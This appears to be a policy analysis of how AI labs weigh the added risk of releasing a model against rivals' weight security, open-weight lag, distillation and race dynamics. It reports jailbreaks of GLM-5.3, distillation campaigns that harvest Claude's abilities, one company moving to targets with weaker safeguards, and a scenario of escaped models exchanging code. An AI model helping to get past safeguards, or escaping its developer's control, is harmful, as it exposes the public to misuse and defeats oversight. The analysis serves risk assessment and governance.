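These figures measure only how likely attackers are to get a model. To estimate the risk of an attack, suppose that having the model raises a criminal group's yearly chance of carrying one out by two percentage points. The release then adds 0.018 × 0.02, or about a 1 in 2,800 chance of an attack each year. That might be tolerable if the attack would shut down a company's website, but not if it would start a pandemic.

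### When one thief could rob both labs

The thefts probably aren't independent. Labs use many of the same chips, cloud providers and software, and a state that can break into one lab can probably break into another. Suppose that thieves who take the lab's weights also take the rival's 80 percent of the time. The lab then adds risk only in the other 20 percent of cases, and its contribution falls from 3 points to 5 × 0.20 = 1 point.

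To work out how much risk its release adds, a lab has to estimate what attackers would have done if they couldn't steal its model. It can't learn this by inspecting the rival, or even from a complete record of thefts. A thief who needs only one good model may steal the lab's and leave the rival's alone. Going by the record, the lab would seem to have added the whole risk, even though the thief might have stolen the rival's model if the lab's had been harder to steal.

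### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the two models as equally dangerous. If the rival's model would do only half as much harm, its theft should count half as much. With *b* at 40 percent, the lab adds the equivalent of 5 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.50) = 4 points, rather than 3.

Two models' overall ability is a poor guide to whether they are equal in the specific ability that makes a release risky. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the general scores that the best public closed models had reached 95 days earlier. But when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking skills, they found it significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A lab worried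 about hacking that relied on the general score would have overestimated how much Kimi K3 reduced the risk added by its own release.

The formula also assumes that the same attackers benefit from either theft. If *b* is 40 percent mainly because a foreign intelligence service might take the rival's weights, it could be only 5 percent for a terrorist group that would have to obtain them some other way. The lab should use 5 percent when estimating the danger from that group.

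The timing of a theft matters because defenders may need only a few months to prepare. If a rival's model has a 40 percent chance of being stolen over a year, and the risk is steady, the chance over three months is only about 12 percent. A theft next autumn wouldn't reduce the risk that a release this winter adds before then.

Finally, the formula counts only whether at least one model is stolen, so a second theft adds no harm. That is reasonable for a single group that needs only one model. But if one group steals the rival's model and another steals the lab's, there are two dangerous groups. If harm grows in proportion to the number of groups, the lab adds its full 5 points no matter how badly the rival guards its weights.

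### Jailbreaks and distillation

Attackers can misuse a hosted model without stealing its weights, so *a* and *b* should cover every way of getting the dangerous ability. Suppose a release raises the chance of theft from 2 to 5 percent and also creates a 10 percent chance that attackers find a lasting jailbreak. The chance that they get the ability from this lab rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent. With *b* at 40 percent, the release adds 12.5 × 0.60 = 7.5 percentage points. Most of the increase comes from the jailbreak, which the lab can still fix.

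Distillation creates a more lasting problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. The largest, by Alibaba, collected over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in skills such as coding or hacking. At its peak, Alibaba collected 10,000 exchanges about every five minutes, though one transcript can contain several exchanges.

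A model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit Claude's safeguards but may gain its dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that these abilities can transfer even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology or hacking. Some abilities may transfer less well than others, though. The Decoder suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on hacking.

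How a model is released matters a great deal. All the distillation campaigns Anthropic saw targeted models on general release, and it saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

A release can also add risk by letting rivals distill the model. If hosted access to Claude helps a Chinese lab publish a strong open-weight model three months sooner, Claude's release caused part of the danger during those three months. When Anthropic decides whether to release a model, it shouldn't count the risk from distilled copies as risk that would have existed anyway.

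In one well-documented case, a company switched to less protected targets. Before it released GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable. By Anthropic's account, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Z.ai gave up. Its employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Z.ai used the other lab's model to solve hacking problems and Opus mainly to grade the answers.

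The case supports the argument that protecting one model achieves less when others are easier to exploit. But Z.ai attacked through the labs' ordinary services, so the case is weak evidence of how thieves choose between weight files. Anthropic itself supplied one of the easier targets, so a lab worried about weak protection elsewhere should start with its own older models.

### How far open-weight models trail

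Nobody needs to steal a model once an equally capable one has open weights, so the lag between closed and open models limits how long a rival's weight security can matter.

Raschka measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on general ability by finding when a public closed model first scored as well as today's best open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates from its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index specific to hacking.

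| Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 months | Raschka |
| General, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 months | Raschka |
| General, January to May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Trend across models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
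| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The lag on hacking is longer than on general ability, but it may be shrinking, since AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. All these figures could understate the real gap, because they count from a closed model's public release, and labs may have had the model privately for some time. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

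GLM-5.3 is the most important recent case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests done for Anthropic, found that the model was good at building complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it was better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but worse than both at developing ways to exploit them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

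Uren's claim was therefore premature in June but much better supported by September. In June the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a much weaker model than Mythos Preview. Today *b* is close to 100 percent for hacking ability at roughly the level of Mythos Preview. For the newest closed models *b* is much lower, and a rival's weight security still matters for them.

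The months of delay can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic has an interest in defending its decision to limit that release, and a flaw remains a risk until users install the fix. Still, the limited release gave defenders a head start, even though a comparable open model soon followed.

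Suppose such a head start would last six months, until open models catch up, and a rival has a steady 40 percent chance per year of having an equal model stolen. The chance of a theft within those six months is about 23 percent. Even if the thief immediately shared the model with every attacker, the average head start would fall only to about 5.3 months. If open models caught up in three months instead, the head start would fall to three months without any theft. With a 90 percent yearly chance of theft and open models still six months behind, the average would fall to about 3.6 months. A lab planning a release should therefore watch the progress of open models at least as closely as its rivals' security, unless it thinks a theft is very likely.

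### GovAI's three steps

The most thorough criticism of these comparisons comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but object to using competitors' models as the baseline, as at least six of the thirteen published safety frameworks did by October 2025. They write that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more people.

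They say that a company wanting to lower its protections on these grounds has to establish three things, and that the companies' frameworks don't explain how to establish any of them.

First, the company must show that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Companies have trouble judging this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and a rival's published scores may be exaggerated or come from different tests. OpenAI has promised to confirm the facts rigorously before it adjusts anything. Rigorous confirmation is possible when the model is public, as in Fasano and colleagues' study of GLM-5.3, but much harder when the rival keeps the model to itself.

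Second, the company must show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It may underestimate them because rivals keep some measures secret, different techniques can work equally well, or it can't reliably measure even its own safeguards. OpenAI's answer is to promise that it will stay more protective than the other developer. It could check this for jailbreaks by attacking both models, but it couldn't check it for weight security.

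Third, the company must show that lowering its own protections wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. That requires a definition of "meaningful" and an estimate of how far it can lower each protection. Anthropic called the increase "small" in its 2025 policy, since replaced, and OpenAI's clause requires that it not be meaningful, but neither company gave a number. Williams and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind reworded its policy in September 2025. The company may now adjust its recommended security levels if a model is not meaningfully different from "publicly available models that have weaker security". The new wording is sound if "publicly available" means models that anyone can download, but not if it includes hosted models that nobody is likely to steal.

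Competitive pressure makes a lab more likely to overestimate *b*, because the lab gains from believing that its rivals are careless. Under the formula, a lab that puts *b* at 90 percent thinks its release adds half a point of risk. If the true figure is 20 percent, the release adds 4 points, eight times as much.

### Would attackers really switch?

For misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk to stay the same after a company lowers its protections to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's risky model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The companies' clauses don't mention any of them, though OpenAI would have to consider them to judge the overall risk.

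Z.ai clearly knew which models were easier to exploit, and it switched. But Z.ai is a leading AI developer, whereas a small group of terrorists may know only the most famous products. Attackers are even less likely to know about a stolen model, because a thief who wants to keep it won't tell anyone. Switching to a stolen model is also harder, because a group that can pay for a hosted account may have no way to obtain terabytes of weights or the computers to run them.

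Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that combined three models to run a network of deceptive dating apps. It used Claude to play invented people, another company's small model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model to make pictures. Z.ai also combined two labs' models. If attackers combine models, a release can add risk even when they already have an equally capable one, because the two may be good at different things.

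### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about theft doesn't carry over to accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or worsens a user's mental illness, the harm depends on how many people use it. Williams and colleagues note that when a second company lowers its protections, more people are exposed. They think the same may be true of structural risks, meaning harm from how AI changes institutions and incentives. The companies can partly answer this objection, because OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's former one apply only to specified dangerous capabilities and so wouldn't excuse worse medical advice.

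Loss of control is a harder case, since the companies do treat it as a catastrophic risk. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, adding a second model with the same chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99 percent, almost double. A rival's failure to contain its model doesn't make the lab's own model less likely to escape. According to the brief, several escaped models might also strengthen each other, for example by exchanging code, so the danger could more than double. Properly applied, OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing the overall risk should prevent the company from relaxing its protections in this case.

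### How standards erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall even if every company judged marginal risk perfectly. The first is a race to the bottom, in which one irresponsible company lowers its protections and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only limits how far its own protections can fall.

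The second is the build-up of small increases in risk, which the brief compares to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, which the companies support, had already warned in June 2025 that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

The formula makes this kind of creep look better than it is. Suppose five labs have equal models and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights, so attackers have about a 23 percent chance of getting at least one model. The labs then relax their security one after another, each raising its own chance of theft to 10 percent. The first lab adds 4.1 percentage points to the attackers' overall chance, while the fifth adds only 3.3 because the others have already made a theft more likely. Each lab can truthfully report a smaller addition than the one before it, even though the overall chance rises to 41 percent.

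Some of the risk can also go uncounted when each lab counts only the risk it adds. If two labs each have a 40 percent chance of losing equal models, each adds 24 points by the formula, but attackers have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. The other 16 points are the chance that both models are stolen, in which case each lab can say that the theft of its own model made no difference.

Courts don't always accept the defense that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some places would hold all the owners liable. A lab that recognized a danger and then weakened its protections because of a rival could find it especially hard to defend itself, since it couldn't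 claim that the harm was unforeseeable. It might also lose the public's trust.

A fixed baseline would prevent much of the creep. The brief mentions several that companies already use, including the models available in a particular year. If the five labs all measured their risk against the models available before any of them relaxed its security, none could use another's later decisions to make its own look safer. They would have to update the baseline when a dangerous ability became public, as it did with GLM-5.3, but a rumor that a rival guards its weights badly wouldn't be enough.

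## How should a lab decide when it cannot tell?

A lab seldom knows whether attackers already have a model as good as its own, but it still has to choose its safeguards and its release date. It can at least work out how sure it needs to be before acting on a guess.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a lab could save money by guarding its weights less strictly. Its decision depends on four quantities:

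- *q*, the lab's confidence that the attackers it worries about already have an equally capable model
- *d*, the amount by which relaxing its safeguards raises the chance of theft
- *L*, the harm to expect if attackers who had no such model get one
- *S*, the money the lab saves

If attackers already have an equal model, stealing this one gives them little. If they don't, relaxing causes *d* × *L* of harm on average. The lab gives that second case a probability of 1 − *q*, so relaxing pays only if

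*d*(1 − *q*)*L* < *S*

This has the same form as the earlier formula *a*(1 − *b*), except that *q* refers to what attackers have now, while *b* referred to thefts in the coming year.

Say that relaxing adds 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft, the harm would be $100 billion, and the lab would save $300 million a year. If attackers have nothing comparable, the average harm is 0.03 × $100 billion, or $3 billion a year, which is ten times the saving. The lab should relax only if it thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of that, so *q* must exceed 90 percent. (These numbers, and those in the later calculations, are illustrative.)

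The threshold depends heavily on *L*, which nobody can estimate well, so a lab that is free to choose *L* can get almost whichever answer it wants. If the harm is $1 trillion, *q* must exceed 99 percent. At $30 billion the threshold is 67 percent, and at $10 billion the lab would break even by relaxing even if attackers had nothing.

*L* also has to include harm to everyone. If a lab counted only its own losses from lawsuits and lost sales, and expected those to be 2 percent of the damage, it would put the average cost of relaxing at $60 million. It would then relax even if it were certain that no attacker had such a model.

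### What better information is worth

At a *q* of 50 percent, the lab in this example should keep its safeguards, because relaxing them would do $1.5 billion of harm on average to save $300 million. Suppose it could find out for certain what attackers have. Half the time it would learn that they already have an equal model, so it could relax the safeguards and save $300 million. The other half of the time it would keep the safeguards. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.50 × $300 million, or $150 million.

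| Confidence that attackers have an equal model (*q*) | Best choice without more information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Keep safeguards | $30 million |
| 50% | Keep safeguards | $150 million |
| 90% | Either | $270 million |
| 95% | Relax | $135 million |
| 99% | Relax | $27 million |

Information is worth most near the threshold, where the lab is most likely to choose wrongly.

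Real evidence is worth less. Suppose *q* is 50 percent and investigators look for signs that attackers are using an equal model. They find signs 60 percent of the time if attackers have one, and raise a false alarm 2 percent of the time if they don't. A positive result lifts *q* to 0.30 ÷ 0.31, or about 97 percent, which is high enough for the lab to relax its safeguards. This search is worth $63 million (0.30 × $300 million − 0.01 × $2.7 billion). If the false alarm rate were 10 percent, a positive result would lift *q* only to 86 percent. The lab would then keep its safeguards whatever the investigators found, so the search would be worth nothing to this decision.

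An audit of a rival has the same problem, because it shows how good the rival's defenses are, while *q* depends on whether someone has already got past them. Suppose one rival is the only place attackers could have got an equal model. The lab thinks there is a 3 percent chance that they have stolen it if the rival meets RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and employees with access, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. An audit that proved the rival's defenses weak would raise *q* only to 20 percent, far below 90. In this case, even a flawless audit wouldn't help a lab that wants to relax unless the auditors also found signs of a theft.

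Other evidence bears on *q* much more directly. If someone publishes the weights of an equal model, *q* rises to nearly 100 percent for any attacker able to run it. A confirmed theft of such weights raises *q* as much for the thief, but not necessarily for anyone else.

### What the money leaves out

A lab that relaxes its safeguards can restore them later, but it can't recover a file that someone has copied in the meantime. That makes waiting more attractive than the threshold suggests. Suppose *q* is 95 percent, so relaxing now would bring a net gain of $150 million over the year on average. If the lab could get a definite answer in three months, it would do better to wait. It would then relax for nine months in the 95 percent of cases where that was safe, and gain about $214 million on average (0.95 × 0.75 × $300 million).

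The calculation also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. The lab and its customers would keep the $300 million, while the harm might fall on people who have never used the model and had no say in the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI made a related point in June, writing that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately settle the rules and safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

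One answer is to set a limit on the chance of mass death that can't be exceeded however much money it would save, and to weigh financial costs only among choices below that limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply such criteria consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. Until governments set a limit, a lab that chooses its own should at least publish it before it has a particular model to sell.

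### Four rules and one unaudited claim

Suppose a rival has an equally capable model and claims to protect it at SL3, but has never been audited. The lab has most of the SL3 controls. It could drop some to save money or add the missing ones to match the rival's claim, and it also has to decide how to release its own model. The table shows what the lab would do under each of four rules.

| Rule | Relax? | Tighten? | Release? |
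|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an absolute standard whatever rivals do | No | Only if the standard requires it | When the model meets the standard |
| Credit only verified claims | No | No | As already planned |
| Weigh all evidence by its reliability | No | Yes, where it is cheap | Give defenders access somewhat sooner or later, as the evidence suggests |
| Release in stages, with conditions for stopping | No | Yes, if the next stage requires it | To selected partners first |

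None of the rules lets the lab relax because of the claim. They differ over tightening and release.

Under an absolute standard, the lab doesn't need to know anything about the rival's security, so it can't be misled about it. If the standard for such a model is SL3, the lab adds whatever controls it is missing, whether or not the rival is telling the truth about having them. Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to this. However, the lab may keep paying to protect a model after an equally capable one has become public. It can avoid most of that waste by revising the standard, but only after public events that anyone can confirm.

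Whether it is cautious to credit only verified claims depends on what the lab assumes when it can't verify one. If it treats the rival's claim as false and the rival's security as weak, it has an excuse to relax. A safe rule would require proof of weakness before the lab relaxes and proof of strength before it tightens, so an unaudited claim would change nothing. Outsiders can easily check whether a lab follows such a rule, but the rule ignores partial evidence, and a lab that would rather not tighten can avoid doing so by never looking for proof. The commitments in Anthropic's Appendix A have this weakness.

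Weighing all the evidence uses more of what the lab knows. Suppose the lab starts with a 40 percent estimate that the rival meets SL3. It thinks a company that does would say so 80 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would still say so 40 percent of the time. The claim raises the estimate to

(0.40 × 0.80) ÷ (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.32 ÷ 0.56, or about 57 percent.

With the same 3 and 20 percent chances of theft as before, *q* falls from about 13 percent to about 10 percent, so the rival's word has some value, but not much. The trouble with this rule is that every number in it is a judgment, and a lab under pressure can adjust several of them slightly without anyone noticing.

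Releasing a model in stages gives the lab time to learn. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that chooses when attackers and defenders get an AI system that is good at finding software flaws. Defenders need longer because they must find a flaw, write a fix, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working attack and can sometimes derive one from the fix. Attackers therefore keep their advantage if both sides get the system at once, and neither side's position changes if nobody gets it. Giving it to defenders first was best for both the defenders and the lab, even after the lab accounted for the downsides of delay.

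Landolt and colleagues got their figures for each side's abilities from a panel of language models, so their ranking of the options is more reliable than any exact length for the first stage. Their result also assumes that attackers remain a generation behind until the public release. A theft from a rival could make that false, but the rival's SL3 claim is mildly reassuring because, at a *q* of 10 percent, the defenders probably still have their head start.

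The conditions for stopping have to be specific. A lab might halt a wider release if testers find a jailbreak that it can't block within a week, if more data leaves its servers than it can explain, or if a partner loses control of a login. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says developers should halt deployment or recall the model if the risk is still unacceptable after further measures. A lab can do that with a hosted model but not with stolen or published weights. Releasing in stages therefore does more to limit misuse by customers than damage from a theft, and an open-weight release can't be an early stage.

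A lab could combine these rules. It could keep an absolute standard as its minimum, demand proof before relaxing any requirement above that minimum, accept weaker evidence for tightening one, and release in stages. This is more complicated to explain, but it requires the strongest evidence for relaxing requirements, which is the decision that could do the most damage.

### Two ways to be wrong

If the lab wrongly decides that rivals are weak and attackers already have an equal model, it relaxes its safeguards, which saves $300 million but causes $3 billion of harm on average, a net loss of $2.7 billion. Wrongly deciding that rivals are strong wastes $300 million on safeguards the lab didn't need. The first mistake costs nine times as much as the second, which is why the threshold is 90 percent.

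Helping defenders can be justified at a much lower *q*. Suppose early access for selected partners costs the lab $20 million, including the added risk, and would prevent $500 million of damage if attackers already have an equal model. Giving access is then worthwhile whenever *q* is above 4 percent. The 10 percent estimate therefore justifies giving defenders access now, even though it is far too low to justify relaxing. If the lab waited because it wrongly assumed its rivals' security was strong, defenders would be left unprepared.

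Tightening security is usually the safer mistake. Suppose *q* is 10 percent and a missing control costs $50 million. If the control cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, it prevents 0.01 × 0.90 × $100 billion, or $900 million of harm on average. The control is well worth its cost even if the rival's claim is false. Matching a rival is a serious mistake only when it means a long delay. A lab that held back its best model for a year to reach a standard nobody else met might lose its lead to a less careful company.

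A lab can also make the opposite mistake. It assumes that a well-protected rival is weak, and so sees no reason to improve its own security. Thieves who want one good model will then find this lab the easier target.

### Why a lab's judgment will tend to favor release

The people who estimate *q* usually work for a company that would profit from a high estimate. This can matter even if they are honest, because a lab that keeps asking until it gets a convenient answer will often get one. If five teams study the question and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly putting *q* above the threshold, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

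The temptation probably grows when a lab is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a repeated race, without knowing when it would end, in which risky moves brought faster progress but also built up danger for the player who made them. Falling behind drove players to unsafe choices. An experimental game is very different from a company with lawyers and a board, but the result suggests checking a lab's reasoning most carefully just after a competitor has overtaken it.

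Giving someone the job of arguing against release would help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Amazon at 10 percent on whether it has designated people to advise and challenge management on risk. Amazon's framework lists several reviewers, but its senior leadership approves the safeguards and reviews the evidence before a launch. A lab could also ask whether it would have accepted evidence of the same quality for the opposite conclusion. For example, a lab that would bring a launch forward because of an anonymous report that a rival's security is poor should also be willing to start work on matching that security if a similar report describes it as excellent.

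### Why a rival may prefer to stay opaque

A company that proves how well it guards its weights gives competitors a benchmark. If it proves that its security is excellent, it may push them to improve, which is good for the public but removes its own advantage. If it admits to weaknesses, it may give them an excuse not to improve. A company that reveals nothing avoids both outcomes, and it faces no consequences under a rule that credits only verified claims.

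Disclosure can also reveal how far ahead a lab is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has proof of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but a competitor may infer that the lab has made a breakthrough and speed up its own research. Labs further ahead lose more when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often.

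Suppose 60 percent of labs with a dangerous finding are well advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning has at least a 50 percent chance of coming from one of these labs. A lab gains 5 units by publishing and loses anywhere from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 4 more units and a less advanced lab loses 1 more. By Ding's formulas, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced labs publish 30 percent of their findings, and the others publish 45 percent. Paying labs to publish would produce more warnings, but the rival would also be more likely to speed up after each one.

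Statements about weight security probably reveal less about a lab's progress than warnings about dangerous capabilities do, but they may still reveal something. A lab that suddenly spends heavily to reach SL4 has presumably built something worth stealing. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. An inspector who tells competitors only whether a lab has passed would be useful for the same reason.

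Labs could also penalize silence. When a rival gives no evidence of its security, a lab could assume that security is average for companies that decline to give evidence, rather than average for the whole industry. A customer or regulator could do the same. Labs mustn't treat this assumption as a reason to relax their own safeguards, though, or each company's secrecy would lead the others to protect their models less.

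### Can knowing more about rivals make things worse?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winning team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, the result is a disaster for everyone.

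A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, where the improved chance of winning from a small cut in safety just offsets the added danger. For *n* teams that level is μ ÷ (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take more risks, so a disaster can happen only if the winner is fairly weak. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is ahead by Δ sets its safety at Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because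 if it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions in a close race.

The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% chance of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
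| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. But labs already know a good deal about their own models, so the practical comparison is between the last two columns. Sharing information is more dangerous in the second row and less dangerous in the third, where the teams care less about losing.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the model more realistic by letting luck affect who wins. Public information is then riskier than private information only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. In less decisive races it is safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard. The paper gives historical examples of both effects. The United States rushed to build missiles in the late 1950s because it wrongly thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and public information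 might have prevented that. But the public launch of Sputnik started a race between two countries that were only months apart.

These results are about capability, but weight security counts as safety in the model. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider what happens if teams can inspect each other's precautions, so their "curse of too much information" is a weak argument against verifying security. It is, however, a good reason to keep information about capabilities, including the size of the weight file, out of whatever labs share.

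News of a theft is a harder case because it concerns capability. A lab that hears a competitor has stolen frontier weights learns that it has a new rival close behind, which is the most dangerous position in the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of technology races, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up, which it could do through theft.

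The model is also based on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, but thieves can steal from any lab whose weights are worth taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. Each side then gets less of the benefit from its own precautions, and both take fewer precautions when neither knows its capability. Weight security is probably closer to this version, which is a reason not to leave it to each lab's self-interest.

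Information about what rivals are doing can have the opposite effect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress on a technology raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop knows that the other will see it and stop too. If each learns this slowly enough, both may continue until the disaster happens. One drawback of faster information is that a firm may wait for its rival to stop first. A check on a rival's safeguards is more like this kind of information than like a ranking of capabilities, so on balance these models favor verifying security.

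### The case against acting alone

A lab that holds back while its rivals carry on may lose its place to them. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation it wanted, according to Quartz (2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a fear among US labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

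These objections are serious when applied to stopping development, but much weaker when applied to strict weight security or a delayed release. A lab that delays a release can keep training and still sell access to selected partners. The argument about China may even favor delay, because a lab that waits gives Chinese competitors less material for distillation.

Whether one lab's restraint leads others to hold back depends on the incentives they face. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, so proof that a rival had stopped wouldn't change its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face this dilemma when the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits. When the risk is high, each firm would rather stop if the other does, so the difficulty is coordinating. Fudenberg and Koh quote a January exchange in which Google DeepMind's chief executive,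 Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

If both men meant what they said, the labs may be closer to the second situation, where a visible and verifiable step by one lab could persuade others to follow. But in the same model, firms that strongly doubt each other's rationality race to disaster in every equilibrium.

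Restraint can also benefit a lab. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early investment can prepare a company for later rules. A lab that acts alone doesn't have to do so forever. If it plans a three-month delay and someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model after one month, it can end the delay then. The delay will still have given defenders an extra month, at the cost of a month of sales. A rumor that a rival is about to launch shouldn't be enough to end the delay, because a lab under pressure will always be able to find such a rumor.

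Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices. The same is true of the risk from rivals. If a lab assumes its rivals will be careless whatever it does, and relaxes its own standards as a result, it gives other labs the same reason to relax theirs.

### What to write down

Outsiders can't check a judgment that exists only in the minds of a few executives. Before a lab gathers evidence about a rival, it could write down the threshold it will use, and afterwards record how each piece of evidence changed its estimate. For the rival with the unaudited SL3 claim, the record might look like this:

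| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Keep all current safeguards, add the missing SL3 controls, give selected partners access |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if a listed event happens |
| Attackers considered | Criminal groups; foreign states assessed separately |
| Threshold, set in advance | *q* above 90% before relaxing anything |
| Values used | *d* = 3 points; *L* = $100 billion, with results for $30 billion and $1 trillion; *S* = $300 million |
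| Estimate of *q* | 13% before the rival's claim, 10% after it |
| Evidence | Rival's own statement, unaudited; no equal open-weight model |
| What would change the decision | An equal open-weight release; a confirmed theft; a failed test of the lab's own controls |
| Interests | Which of the people deciding would gain from an earlier release |
| Dissent | Objections from staff, with the reply |

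The lab could publish nearly all of this. It should withhold the rival's name and any weakness that would help a thief, but show those to an outside reviewer. Readers could redo the arithmetic with their own value of *L*, and the reviewer could say whether the evidence supports the estimate of *q*.

Anthropic already has some checks on what it publishes about risk. It shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could object if the public version misleads. When it commissions a full external review, it asks the reviewers to publish their disagreements and to say whether any of the redactions matter to them. But its policy doesn't require it to state in advance how confident it must be about a rival, and unless it does, readers can't tell whether it later changed the threshold.

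Later events can test some of these estimates. Most thefts stay secret, so a lab may never learn whether *q* was right. But it can record when it expects an equal open-weight model to appear, and everyone will see when one does. If a lab keeps predicting that attackers will have an equal open-weight model within two months, and each one takes six, readers will have reason to put less trust in its next argument for releasing early.
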